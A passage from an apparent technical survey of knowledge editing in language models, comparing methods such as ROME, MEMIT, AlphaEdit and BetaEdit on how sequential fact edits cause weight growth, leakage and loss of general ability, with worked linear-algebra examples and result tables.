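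MEMIT's failure is harder to blame on one bad edit. The researchers used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts into GPT-J, again one at a time. The model lost only about a third as many earlier facts as it had with ROME, and the sudden phase began after about 1,400 edits. The edit that triggered the failure did not cause one when it was the first edit made to a fresh model, so the failure must have depended on the edits before it. The weights of the edited layers had moved steadily away from their original values, and the distance began to spike when the failure began.

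GPT-J's scores on the four language tasks held up under MEMIT, while GPT-2 XL's declined gradually. GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before the sudden failure. With limited fine-tuning, the decline was only gradual, but the model kept just a handful of earlier facts at any time. With MEND, the model lost earlier facts almost at once.

### How many edits general abilities survive

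At about the same time, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of tests in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B with facts from zsRE, using ROME, MEMIT, MEND and the knowledge-neuron editor. They tested the models without worked examples on eight tasks: mathematics, inference, two kinds of question answering, dialogue, summarization, finding names in text, and sentiment.

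A single edit with the knowledge-neuron editor cut LLaMA-1's scores to almost zero on all eight tasks. Some of these tasks offer only two answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent, and a score near zero suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers. After ROME edits, the scores fluctuated a good deal but trended downward.

Gu and colleagues also found that larger batches usually did more harm, even when MEND or MEMIT inserted the whole batch at once. Computing the edits together prevents new facts from overwriting one another, but fitting more facts still requires a larger change to the matrix.

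Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested more models and methods. They used GPT-2 XL, six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tests covered academic knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, common sense, reading, truthfulness and recognizing toxic text. Most experiments inserted one fact at a time.

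In Llama2-7B, most methods did little harm with fewer than 20 edits. The knowledge-neuron editor was again an exception, and its scores dropped sharply after fewer than ten edits. ROME lowered scores seriously as the number of edits grew, while PMET, a variant of MEMIT, left them almost unchanged after hundreds of edits. The evidence on MEND is unclear because the paper lists it with ROME among the damaging methods in one place and with PMET among the safest in others.

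After 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Li and colleagues call this the muting effect. The two kinds of output might get very different fluency scores, since an empty string contains no n-grams and random characters can have high entropy.

Instruction tuning slowed the decline, most clearly with MEMIT, but didn't prevent it. Larger Pythia models lost ability more slowly than smaller ones under ROME, but size made no apparent difference under MEMIT or PMET. The paper's general conclusion that larger models withstand editing better therefore applies to only some methods. None of its models had more than 12 billion parameters, so it also provides little evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

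Li and colleagues report that a few dozen edits could also weaken safety, as measured by tests of truthfulness and toxicity. For many methods, though, the scores rose again after 100 edits. Li and colleagues suspect the rise came from disruption of the model's knowledge, so it is probably not a sign of recovery.

How many edits a model can withstand depends heavily on the test. GPT-J could still judge sentiment after more than a thousand MEMIT edits, but in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Llama2-7b had lost nearly all its ability to answer factual questions from memory after 107. The models also differed, so the tests can't explain the whole gap. Methods have improved since, but *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) still finds that many locate-then-edit methods break down within a few thousand sequential edits.

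### Growing weights

The damage grows as the edits change the weights more. Gu and colleagues summed the absolute changes to all the entries of the matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, and found a total of about 9,100 after one edit, 27,100 after five and 63,200 after 15. The share of weights that changed by more than 17 per cent of their original value rose from 10 to 52 per cent. This share exaggerates the change somewhat, because even a tiny shift is a large percentage of a weight near zero. To reduce the damage, Gu and colleagues proposed RECT, which discards the smallest relative changes.

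The matrix's overall size also grows, as measured by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the edits' changes are unrelated to one another and to the original weights, they rarely cancel, and the squared norms add up. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) shows this growth in GPT-2 XL after 100, 500 and 2,000 edits, while the norms of the unedited layers stay constant.

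Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) measured what this growth does to the rest of the model. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, the first version of *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, they inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into Llama3-8B in successive batches of 100, changing layers 4 to 8. The norm of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT, and doubled with AlphaEdit, a variant that restricts the direction of each change. The norm increased at every update.

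A matrix with a larger norm adds longer vectors to the running sum. The model rescales this sum before predicting the next word, so when one contribution grows, the others make up a smaller share of the result. Suppose two contributions are equally long and at right angles. After the sum is rescaled to length 1, each has a component of 0.71. If one contribution becomes ten times as long, its component rises to 0.995 and the other's falls to 0.10. The part of the model that produces the smaller contribution still computes the same vector, but that vector now has little influence on the prediction.

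The researchers measured the length of each attention and MLP contribution on 30,000 Wikipedia examples. In the unedited model, layer 8's MLP accounted for about 1 per cent of the total. After 10,000 edits, it accounted for 7 per cent with AlphaEdit and almost 40 per cent with MEMIT. The five edited layers together made up 85 per cent of the total after MEMIT, leaving 15 per cent for all the attention layers and the remaining MLP layers.

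This suggests why many edits can succeed while the model gets worse. A long vector from the edited layers can override what the rest of the model would have predicted, including the old fact, but the rest of the model also supplies grammar, context and knowledge of other subjects. Eventually the edits fail as well. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, Llama3-8B scored about 50 per cent on edit success, rewording and neighbours, as GPT-J did after ROME. Its n-gram entropy was 3.7 bits, which means its text was about as varied as if it had only 13 equally common n-grams.

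Gupta and colleagues tested whether the growth causes the decline or only accompanies it. They added a term to MEMIT's objective that penalizes the size of the change. In a separate test, they ended the search for each new value as soon as the new object became the most probable answer, which reduces overfitting. The table shows the results after 10,000 edits.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Rewording | Neighbours | N-gram entropy |
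|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| Llama3-8B | With size penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| Llama3-8B | With shorter search | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| Llama2-7B | MEMIT | 81.0 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 443 |
| Llama2-7B | With size penalty | 90.9 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 540 |
| Llama2-7B | With shorter search | 88.4 | 70.8 | 65.9 | 542 |

The penalty raised edit success in both models and preserved their scores on six general tasks for much longer, which is good evidence that weight growth contributes to the loss of ability. But the penalty did not make Llama3-8B's text less repetitive, and it slightly lowered entropy in GPT-2 XL, from 517 to 505. The shorter search made the text more varied in all three models. Repetition therefore seems to come at least partly from values that promote the new object too strongly, and limiting the size of the weights may not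 be enough to restore fluency.

### Later edits start from a damaged model

Another problem besides growth is that each edit changes the starting point for the next. MEMIT's preservation term compares the new matrix with the current one, so if 500 edits have shifted the value for some ordinary key, the term favors keeping the shifted value. Nothing in the objective pulls it back to the original, so small errors can accumulate.

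The keys can change too. When an editor alters layer 4, the hidden states entering layers 5 to 8 change, and so do the keys there. MEMIT accounts for this within a batch by recomputing the keys after each layer. But an earlier fact's value in layer 8 was stored under the key its subject had at the time. After many more edits to the layers below, the same name produces a different key, and the matrix may no longer return the stored value. The sample of ordinary keys used to compute $C$ also goes out of date if the editor collects it only once, from the original model.

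Keys can't change in this way within ROME's single edited layer, because the layers below it keep their original weights and produce the same keys as before. Models edited with ROME still decline gradually, so changing keys can't be the only cause. Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the layers of a model learn to work together in training, so as one layer drifts from its original weights, the unedited layers above it receive inputs they have never had to process.

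The new values may also grow along with the weights. Once earlier edits have made the hidden states longer, a new value has to be longer to have the same effect, and storing it increases the norm of the matrix again. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* supports this idea by showing that edit success falls as the norm of the weights rises sharply during sequential MEMIT editing. Scaling each new value back to a length typical of the original model, without changing its direction, delayed the decline by a factor of more than four on average. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) likewise describes collapse as a systematic drift away from the original model, and finds that the methods it examines for long sequences share a normalization step.

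### Large batches in diffusion models

All of these experiments used models that generate text from left to right. Park and Jo (2026) applied MEMIT to masked diffusion models in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. These models start with a row of blanks, called masks, and fill in some of them at each step. Every position can attend to every other, including later ones.

In diffusion models, causal tracing pointed to the same layers and token as in ordinary models. Edits there worked well for one-token answers but often failed for longer ones. With four-token answers, edits succeeded 27 per cent of the time in LLaDA, a diffusion model, and 89 per cent of the time in Llama 3, an ordinary model of the same size. MEMIT had searched for its values with the whole answer masked, but the model later has to continue from a partly filled answer. In 60 to 74 per cent of LLaDA's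 failures, only some of the output's tokens were right. Including partly filled answers in the search raised LLaDA's success on four-token answers to 73 per cent.

Park and Jo also inserted batches of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 facts into the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. They measured average accuracy on six general tasks, the n-gram entropy (in bits) of 64-token texts, and how often the models gave the right answer about neighbouring subjects. The table shows the results for MEMIT without the correction for longer answers.

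| Model | Measure | No edit | 500 facts | 1,000 facts | 2,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | General tasks | 76.3 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| LLaDA | N-gram entropy | 5.37 | 5.38 | 5.46 | 5.49 |
| LLaDA | Neighbours | 17.7 | 19.2 | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Dream | General tasks | 70.5 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 72.0 |
| Dream | N-gram entropy | 4.43 | 4.68 | 4.45 | 4.64 |
| Dream | Neighbours | 17.4 | 20.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 |

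None of the scores declines steadily as the batch grows. The entropy figures make widespread repetition unlikely, but each is an average over only 100 prompts and doesn't measure whether the text makes sense. The neighbour scores are weaker evidence because the unedited models answered fewer than one in five of these prompts correctly, so the scores had little room to fall.

The batch experiment on diffusion models included no ordinary models for comparison, so it doesn't show that diffusion models withstand editing better. The entropy of GPT-J, an ordinary model, also barely changed after a batch of 10,000 facts.

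This experiment also gives no direct evidence about sequential editing. MEMIT computed each batch jointly, so no later update could disturb a fact already inserted, and no update started from weights that an earlier batch had changed. A direct test would insert the same 2,000 facts one at a time, or in many small batches, and measure the generated text along the way. Diffusion models also add their layers' outputs into a running sum, so repeated edits could make a few layers dominate in them too.

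## Constraints that limit the damage of repeated edits

MEMIT's original objective limits changes to how the model processes a sample of ordinary text, but it doesn't protect earlier edits and has no term that moves drifted weights back toward their original values. Some methods trim each weight change after computing it, to keep it small. Others restrict the direction of the change from the start, or include past edits in every new computation.

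### Trimming each change

Gu and colleagues noticed that most entries in a ROME edit barely alter the original weights. In single edits to GPT-2 XL, only a fifth of the entries changed their weight by more than 7.7 per cent. Their method, RECT, calculates the relative change for each entry,

$$\delta_{ij} = \left|\frac{\Delta_{ij}}{W_{ij}}\right|$$

keeps the entries where it is largest, and sets the others to zero. This can keep some entries that do little for the edit, since relative change exaggerates small shifts in weights near zero.

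When RECT kept the top 40 per cent of entries, it preserved more than 94 per cent of edit success and generalization and improved locality. Keeping a random 40 per cent worked less well. Keeping only the top 20 per cent made the edits less effective, because the shift in a key's value is a sum over many entries and each deletion can leave it further from its target. Edited models kept more of their ability to summarize and answer questions with RECT than without it, but sentiment analysis remained a problem. Gu and colleagues left open whether RECT would still help after many more edits.

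PRUNE, from *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), limits a matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of its rank-one pieces. It does this to control the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. When this number is high, a small change in the input can cause a proportionally much larger change in the output. In Llama2-7B, a steep rise in the condition number often came with a rapid loss of general ability, although this correlation alone doesn't show which caused the other.

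*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) criticizes PRUNE for limiting the strength of a change regardless of its direction. PRUNE may therefore weaken a useful part of an edit while letting through a part that disturbs directions the model depends on. The paper's method, REVIVE, removes the parts of an update that would interfere with the strongest directions of the original weights. The paper tests it on up to 20,000 sequential edits. The experiment by Shihab and colleagues supports the idea that these directions need protection, since deleting the strongest 1 per cent of them ruined much of a model's mathematical ability.

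SPHERE, from *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), has a similar aim. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues describe it as projecting each change away from the core directions of the original weights. An appendix to their paper instead describes removing the weakest directions, which wouldn't serve this purpose. In the SPHERE paper's own tests on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, edit success on CounterFact was only 53 per cent in one model and 61 per cent in the other. Their n-gram entropies were 552 and 613, so neither model had started repeating itself endlessly.

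### Projecting the change into the null space

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the direction of a change while computing it. The change must lie in the null space of the preserved keys, which here means the directions at right angles to all of those keys. Such a change does not alter the preserved keys' values, however large it is.

In two dimensions, let $W$ again be the identity matrix, and suppose that $(1, 0)$ is the only preserved key. The null space is then the vertical direction, and the matrix that projects onto it is

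$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The editor wants the key $k_* = (1, 1)$ to return $(1, 3)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, so the needed change is $(0, 2)$. The smallest change that achieves this within the null space has the same form as ROME's, with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(Pk_*)^T}{(Pk_*)^T k_*} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

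The preserved key still returns exactly $(1, 0)$, but the output for the nearby key $(1, 0.1)$, which is not in the sample, shifts by 0.2. The projection does not guarantee that outputs stay the same for keys outside the sample, even those close to a preserved key.

AlphaEdit's full objective has two more terms. If $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values and $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, it minimizes

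$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

The middle term keeps the change small and the calculation stable. In the two-dimensional example, it would halve the change, so $k_*$ would return $(1, 2)$. The last term protects earlier edits. There is no longer a term for ordinary text because the projection is supposed to protect it.

To construct $P$, Fang and colleagues collect 100,000 keys from Wikipedia facts and form the matrix $C = KK^T$, which has the same null space as the keys. They compute the eigenvectors of $C$, which are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how large the keys' components are along it. They discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and project onto the rest. $P$ needs to be computed only once per layer, and applying it adds one line of code to MEMIT.

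The table shows their results for Llama3-8B after 2,000 sequential edits from CounterFact.

| Method | Edit success | Rewording | Neighbours | N-gram entropy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 635.2 | 24.1 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437.4 | 6.6 |
| PRUNE | 68.3 | 64.8 | 49.8 | 418.0 | 5.9 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 526.6 | 20.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622.5 | 32.4 |

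AlphaEdit inserted nearly all the facts and kept n-gram entropy close to normal, while MEMIT made the edited model's text very repetitive. RECT prevented about half of MEMIT's entropy loss. PRUNE did not help here, and in GPT-J it did much worse than MEMIT, with an edit success rate on zsRE of 0.15 per cent compared with MEMIT's 94.9 per cent.

Even with AlphaEdit, the score on neighbouring subjects fell by more than 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that preserved knowledge stays intact. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, because AlphaEdit also protects earlier edits. AlphaEdit has done worse on longer sequences. In *SCAN*, Liu and colleagues compared methods including RECT and AlphaEdit, and report that existing methods got steadily worse over 3,000 sequential edits.

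### Why the protection leaks

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) traces part of the problem to the null space. With a large sample of real keys, $C$ usually has no eigenvalue of exactly zero. No direction is then perpendicular to every preserved key, so a strict projection would rule out all edits. AlphaEdit therefore treats small eigenvalues as zero, which makes its null space only approximate.

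If the sample in the two-dimensional example includes $(1, 0.1)$ as well as $(1, 0)$, no direction in the plane is at right angles to both keys. The eigenvalues of $C$ are about 2.005 and 0.005, and since the smaller one is below 0.01, AlphaEdit's rule would still allow changes along its eigenvector. Without the regularizing term, the edit then shifts the second entry of both preserved keys' values by about 0.1, in opposite directions. Adding $(1, 0.1)$ to the sample therefore reduces the damage to that key, but $(1, 0)$ is no longer fully protected.

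Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, prove when the guarantee holds. Any AlphaEdit update can be written as $DP$ for some matrix $D$, so it shifts the preserved values by $DPK$. The shift is certain to be zero only if $PK$ is exactly zero. If $PK$ is small but nonzero, a large $D$ can still make the shift substantial.

One such shift may be harmless, but the shifts can add up. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues measured the total as

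$$\text{leakage} = \|(W + \Delta)K - V\|$$

where $\Delta$ is the sum of all the edits so far. Over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. MEMIT at least penalizes changes to the preserved values, whereas AlphaEdit has dropped that penalty and relies on the projection alone.

BetaEdit restores the penalty while keeping the projection. It also counts the keys of past edits as preserved keys when it constructs $P$. Recomputing $P$ after every edit would be slow, so BetaEdit does it only at intervals, such as every 1,000 edits. Liu and colleagues report that BetaEdit still worked after 10,000 sequential edits, when most of the other methods had edit success near zero.

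Combining edits from several sources can also undo the projection. Sugawara and Okada considered institutions that each edit a copy of the same model and then merge their changes without sharing the facts. They split 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among such institutions and merged them with a rule designed for MEMIT. Edit success was 79.7 per cent, compared with 97.1 when a single editor made all the edits, and the score for neighbouring subjects was 60.2, compared with 64.4.

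The merging rule multiplies each institution's change by a different matrix, which can move part of the change out of the null space and so affect the preserved keys. Up to 14 per cent of the merged change, measured by its norm, lay outside the null space. A simple average would avoid this problem because it only rescales the changes. Sugawara and Okada instead derived weights that match AlphaEdit's formula, which kept the merged change in the null space and recovered most of the lost edit success.

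### Carrying past edits into each computation

To protect earlier edits without a projection, an editor can add their keys to MEMIT's formula. Let $r_t$ be the gap between the wanted and current value for fact $t$, and let $C$ stand for the ordinary keys as MEMIT weights them. The update is

$$\Delta_t = r_t k_t^T\Big(C + \sum_{s=1}^{t} k_s k_s^T\Big)^{-1}$$

Including the history adds every previously edited key to a sum that would otherwise contain only the new key $k_t$, so the sum also penalizes changes to the values of those earlier keys.

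In the earlier two-dimensional example, a second ROME edit undid about two thirds of the first. If the second edit adds the first key to $C$, the key $(1, 1)$ returns $(1, 2.27)$ instead of $(1, 1.68)$, and the first edit loses just over a third of its effect.

It is less obvious why protecting past edits should also protect the model's general abilities. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues explain this through the size of the total change:

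$$\Big\|\sum_t \Delta_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_t \|\Delta_t\|^2 + 2\sum_{s<t}\langle \Delta_s, \Delta_t\rangle$$

The term $\langle \Delta_s, \Delta_t\rangle$ measures how much two changes point in the same direction. If many edits share a direction, these terms are positive and the total change grows quickly. Including past keys turns each new change away from earlier ones, which reduces the overlap. Liu and colleagues prove that the total change is then smaller than it would be without past keys, provided no two changes point in opposing directions.

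Because the two edits in the example partly oppose each other, protecting the first edit makes the total change larger, with a norm of 1.14 instead of 0.86. In the paper's experiment with 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, however, the total change was consistently smaller when earlier edits were protected.

They also tested whether any method of restraining the updates would work as well. They doubled the weight that MEMIT gives to ordinary text, replaced the past keys with keys from randomly chosen subjects, and applied RECT. All three slowed the growth somewhat but notably reduced edit success. The random keys are the most informative control because they strengthen the penalty without protecting the facts the model has just learned. The choice of keys to protect therefore seems to matter, as well as how strongly the editor limits each change.

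### How fast the weights can grow

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives upper bounds on the norm of the edited matrix, assuming that no gap is longer than $\rho$ and no key is longer than $\kappa$. Every update has the form $r_t k_t^T A_t^{-1}$, and the methods differ in what $A_t$ contains.

Without history, $A_t$ is $C + k_t k_t^T$, and a standard identity for inverses gives

$$A_t^{-1}k_t = \frac{C^{-1}k_t}{1 + k_t^T C^{-1} k_t}$$

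Let $\mu$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $C$, and write $s^2$ for $k_t^T C^{-1} k_t$. The length of the numerator is at most $s/\sqrt{\mu}$, so the length of the whole expression is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu}}\cdot\frac{s}{1+s^2} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\mu}}$$

because $s/(1+s^2)$ never exceeds one half. Each edit can therefore add up to $\rho/(2\sqrt{\mu})$ to the norm, no matter how many came before it. After $t$ edits,

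$$\|W_t\| \le \|W_0\| + \frac{\rho}{2\sqrt{\mu}}\,t$$

which is linear growth.

With history, $A_t$ contains the keys of all $t$ edits. Liu and colleagues assume that these keys are spread over every direction, so that $A_t$ is at least $\alpha t$ in each of them, for some positive number $\alpha$. Its inverse is then at most $1/(\alpha t)$, and edit number $t$ can add no more than $\rho\kappa/(\alpha t)$. Adding up all the edits gives

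$$\|W_t\| \le \|W_0\| + \frac{\rho\kappa}{\alpha}\Big(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1t\Big) \le \|W_0\| + \frac{\rho\kappa}{\alpha}(1 + \log t)$$

A batch edit computes the total change for all $t$ facts at once:

$$W_t - W_0 = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i k_i^T\Big)A_t^{-1}$$

The sum in brackets has a norm of at most $t\rho\kappa$, and the inverse is again at most $1/(\alpha t)$. The two factors of $t$ cancel, leaving

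$$\|W_t\| \le \|W_0\| + \frac{\rho\kappa}{\alpha}$$

however many facts there are. A method that only adds history divides the tenth edit by roughly $10\alpha$ when it makes that edit, and never revises it. The batch solution scales all the earlier edits down again as new ones arrive.

A case with a single weight shows how different these rates are. Suppose every key, every gap, and $C$ equal 1. After 10,000 edits, the weight has moved by 5,000 without history, about 8.8 with history, and just under 1 in the batch solution. This is a worst case, because in the sequential methods the gap stays at 1 only if each new value is further out than the last.

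The assumption about the keys is also strong. In Llama3-8B, the keys have 14,336 entries, and the keys from 10,000 edits can't span that many dimensions. Past edits contribute nothing in the remaining directions, so $\alpha$ would be zero. Strictly speaking, the logarithmic and constant limits therefore don't apply to the sequences tested on this model. Without the assumption, reasoning like that for the first case still shows that the batch solution grows no faster than $\sqrt{t}$, which is much slower than linear growth.

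Trimming updates with RECT, PRUNE or SPHERE can't change any of these rates. These methods make an update smaller, or at least no larger, so the underlying method's limit still applies, but the worst case may grow just as fast in the long run.

In the experiments, the methods ranked in the order the theory predicts. Without history, the weights grew rapidly and the models failed within a few hundred edits, while models edited with history lasted for thousands. But MEMIT with history still broke down at around 6,000 edits, when the norm grew much faster than logarithmically and accuracy on a sentiment test fell sharply. Liu and colleagues point out that keys and gaps can lengthen as the weights grow, so $\rho$ and $\kappa$ are no longer fixed. The limits therefore describe the stable period better than the collapse.

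### Reproducing the batch solution at every step

An editor who receives facts one at a time can still compute what a batch edit would have produced. Let $\Delta_j$ be the batch solution for the first $j$ facts, and measure every gap $r_i$ from the original weights, so that $r_i = v_i - W_0k_i$. The batch formula can be written as

$$\Delta_j A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} r_i k_i^T$$

The next fact, with key $k$ and gap $r$, adds $kk^T$ to $A_j$ and $rk^T$ to the sum. Hence

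$$\Delta_{j+1}A_{j+1} = \Delta_j A_j + r k^T = \Delta_j(A_{j+1} - kk^T) + r k^T$$

and multiplying by the inverse of $A_{j+1}$ gives

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + (r - \Delta_j k)\,k^T A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

The term $\Delta_j k$ is the effect of earlier edits on the new key, and the update corrects for it. The editor doesn't have to store the old facts. For five layers of Llama3-8B, the main extra requirement is about 1 GB of memory to hold the original weights.

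Since $r$ is $v - W_0k$, the bracket equals $v - W_jk$, the gap that remains in the current model. An ordinary update with history would therefore give the same result if the values were fixed in advance. But editors usually search for each new value in the already edited model, so the values can drift as the weights change. Computing them with the original model removes that source of drift.

Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits, one at a time, to each of four models: GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT. Edit success means the new answer is the model's top choice. SST-2 is the sentiment test.

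| Dataset | Edits | Edit success | Rewording | Locality | MMLU | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| CounterFact | 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 84.0 |
| CounterFact | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| zsRE | 5,000 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 37.8 | 74.5 | 82.5 |
| zsRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 | 82.5 |

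The model kept most of its new facts and showed no sign of collapse. On CounterFact, the norm of the most affected layer rose by a quarter between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, from 170 to 212, and the other four edited layers changed less. The small drops on the general tests may be due to chance, since every score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that each test had only about 200 questions. The results don't include the unedited model, so they can't show any harm from the first 1,000 edits. About half of the reworded CounterFact prompts failed, so the edits generalized only modestly.

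Liu and colleagues define locality as the share of unrelated prompts for which the edited model's top answer is still the original one. Locality scores on CounterFact are low, apparently because "original" means the dataset's true answer, which the unedited model seldom gives as its top choice. If it meant the model's own earlier answer, an unedited model would score 100 per cent. But GRACE and SERAC, two methods that leave the weights alone, scored only about 22 per cent on Llama3-8B-Instruct in the same test.

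This makes the scores of GRACE and SERAC a useful substitute for a missing baseline. The next table compares their scores after 10,000 CounterFact edits with those of the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT after 6,000.

| Model | Edit success | Rewording | Locality | Locality with GRACE and SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 96.4 | 69.7 | 21.5 | 21.6 |
| GPT-J | 98.0 | 68.1 | 12.5 | 12.0–12.5 |
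| GPT-2 XL | 97.0 | 72.2 | 9.8 | 10.2–10.6 |

The edits barely reduced locality in these three models by this measure. There is no such comparison for Qwen3-8B, but *BetaEdit* reports that a smaller unedited model, Qwen3-4B, scored between 14 and 15 per cent on a similar test. If Qwen3-8B started near that level, it had lost about a fifth of its locality after 1,000 edits and about two fifths after 10,000. So the low scores mostly reflect a hard test, but locality also fell.

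None of these tests measures whether the edited model can still write fluently. Liu and colleagues report no n-gram entropy, perplexity or judgements of generated text. In one of their general tests, the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, but a model can pass that test and still produce repetitive or incoherent text.

They also tested trimming directly by adding RECT, PRUNE, SPHERE and a related method, AdaEdit, to a version of AlphaEdit without history on Llama3-8B-Instruct. All four delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits, and fewer edits succeeded when the trimming was stronger. Adding them to AlphaEdit with history helped little compared with making it batch-equivalent. They did not test REVIVE, so its result over 20,000 edits remains unchecked here.

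The equivalence is mathematically exact, but computers round numbers. The fastest implementation updates both the inverse and the weights from their previous values, so rounding errors carry over from one edit to the next. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, this version's edit success was 81.2 per cent, compared with 91.3 per cent for a true batch edit. Recomputing the inverse each time raised it to 88.2 per cent, and only recomputing the whole change from the original weights matched the batch edit. Liu and colleagues report that their method takes nine hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B, compared with 16 for MEMIT, but they timed the fast version. The accurate version would lose much of this advantage because, like MEMIT, it has to invert a large matrix for every edit.

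The guarantee also requires the keys and gaps to stay fixed throughout. They stay fixed if the editor changes a single layer, or treats several layers as independent problems and takes all their keys from the original model. MEMIT's usual procedure doesn't meet this requirement because changing one layer alters the keys of the layers above.

Liu and colleagues tried their update with that procedure anyway. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, edit success was 89.7 per cent with values computed from the original model, 93.8 per cent with values from the current model, and 92.1 per cent with a batch edit. On zsRE, values from the current model gave 98.3 per cent, seven points higher than the batch edit. The proof requires fixed values, but they do not always give the best results in practice, at least when several layers depend on one another.

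## Fine-tuning, learned editors and external memory

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit store a new value under the key at the subject's last token, so each edit must specify which words name the subject. Fine-tuning needs only a prompt and its new answer, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the answer is probable. Other editors train a second network to produce the weight change, or leave the weights unchanged and keep new facts in a separate memory.

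### Why training on one statement affects other subjects

Suppose someone fine-tunes one layer's $W_{proj}$ on the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown Paris". Let $k_i$ be the key at token $i$ of the prompt, and let $\delta_i$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the layer's output at that token. The gradient for the whole matrix is then

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_i \delta_i k_i^T$$

and one training step of size $\eta$ shifts the output for any other key $k$ by

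$$-\eta \sum_i \delta_i\,(k_i^T k)$$

Any key that resembles one of the prompt's keys therefore receives part of the change. The prompt's keys include those at "Needle", "is", "in" and "downtown", and a prompt about Pike Place Market produces keys similar to the last three. This probably explains why Zhang and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning made the new object the likely answer for other subjects with the same relation, while ROME hardly changed the answers for those subjects.

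Gradient descent also has no equivalent of $C$, which steers ROME's change away from well-used directions. In the two-dimensional example, reducing the squared error for the key $(1, 1)$ by gradient descent gives the same result as setting $C$ to the identity. The output for the common key then shifts by 1, compared with 0.4 for ROME.

*KLOD* points to a further problem in the usual training loss, cross-entropy. If $z_v$ is the score that the model gives token $v$ and $z_*$ is the score of the new answer, the loss is

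$$-\log p_* = -z_* + \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

Training can reduce the loss by raising the score of "Paris" or by lowering the scores of other tokens, and the formula does nothing to preserve the order of those other tokens. The loss also keeps falling as the probability of "Paris" approaches 1, so training keeps strengthening an answer the model already ranks first.

A common remedy is to cap how far any single weight can move. If the cap is $\varepsilon$, each entry of the output for a key $k$ can shift by at most

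$$\varepsilon \sum_j |k_j|$$

Capping the weight change protects unrelated keys, but it also weakens the edit's effect on the edited key and on keys from reworded prompts, because the cap doesn't direct the change at the right subject. In Meng and colleagues' zsRE test on GPT-2 XL, the cap lowered edit success only from 99.6 to 92.3 per cent, but it lowered success on reworded questions from 82.1 to 47.2 per cent.

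### Recovering fluency with ordinary text

In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) changed the training data and the loss. They trained GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact facts together using LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a small low-rank addition to them.

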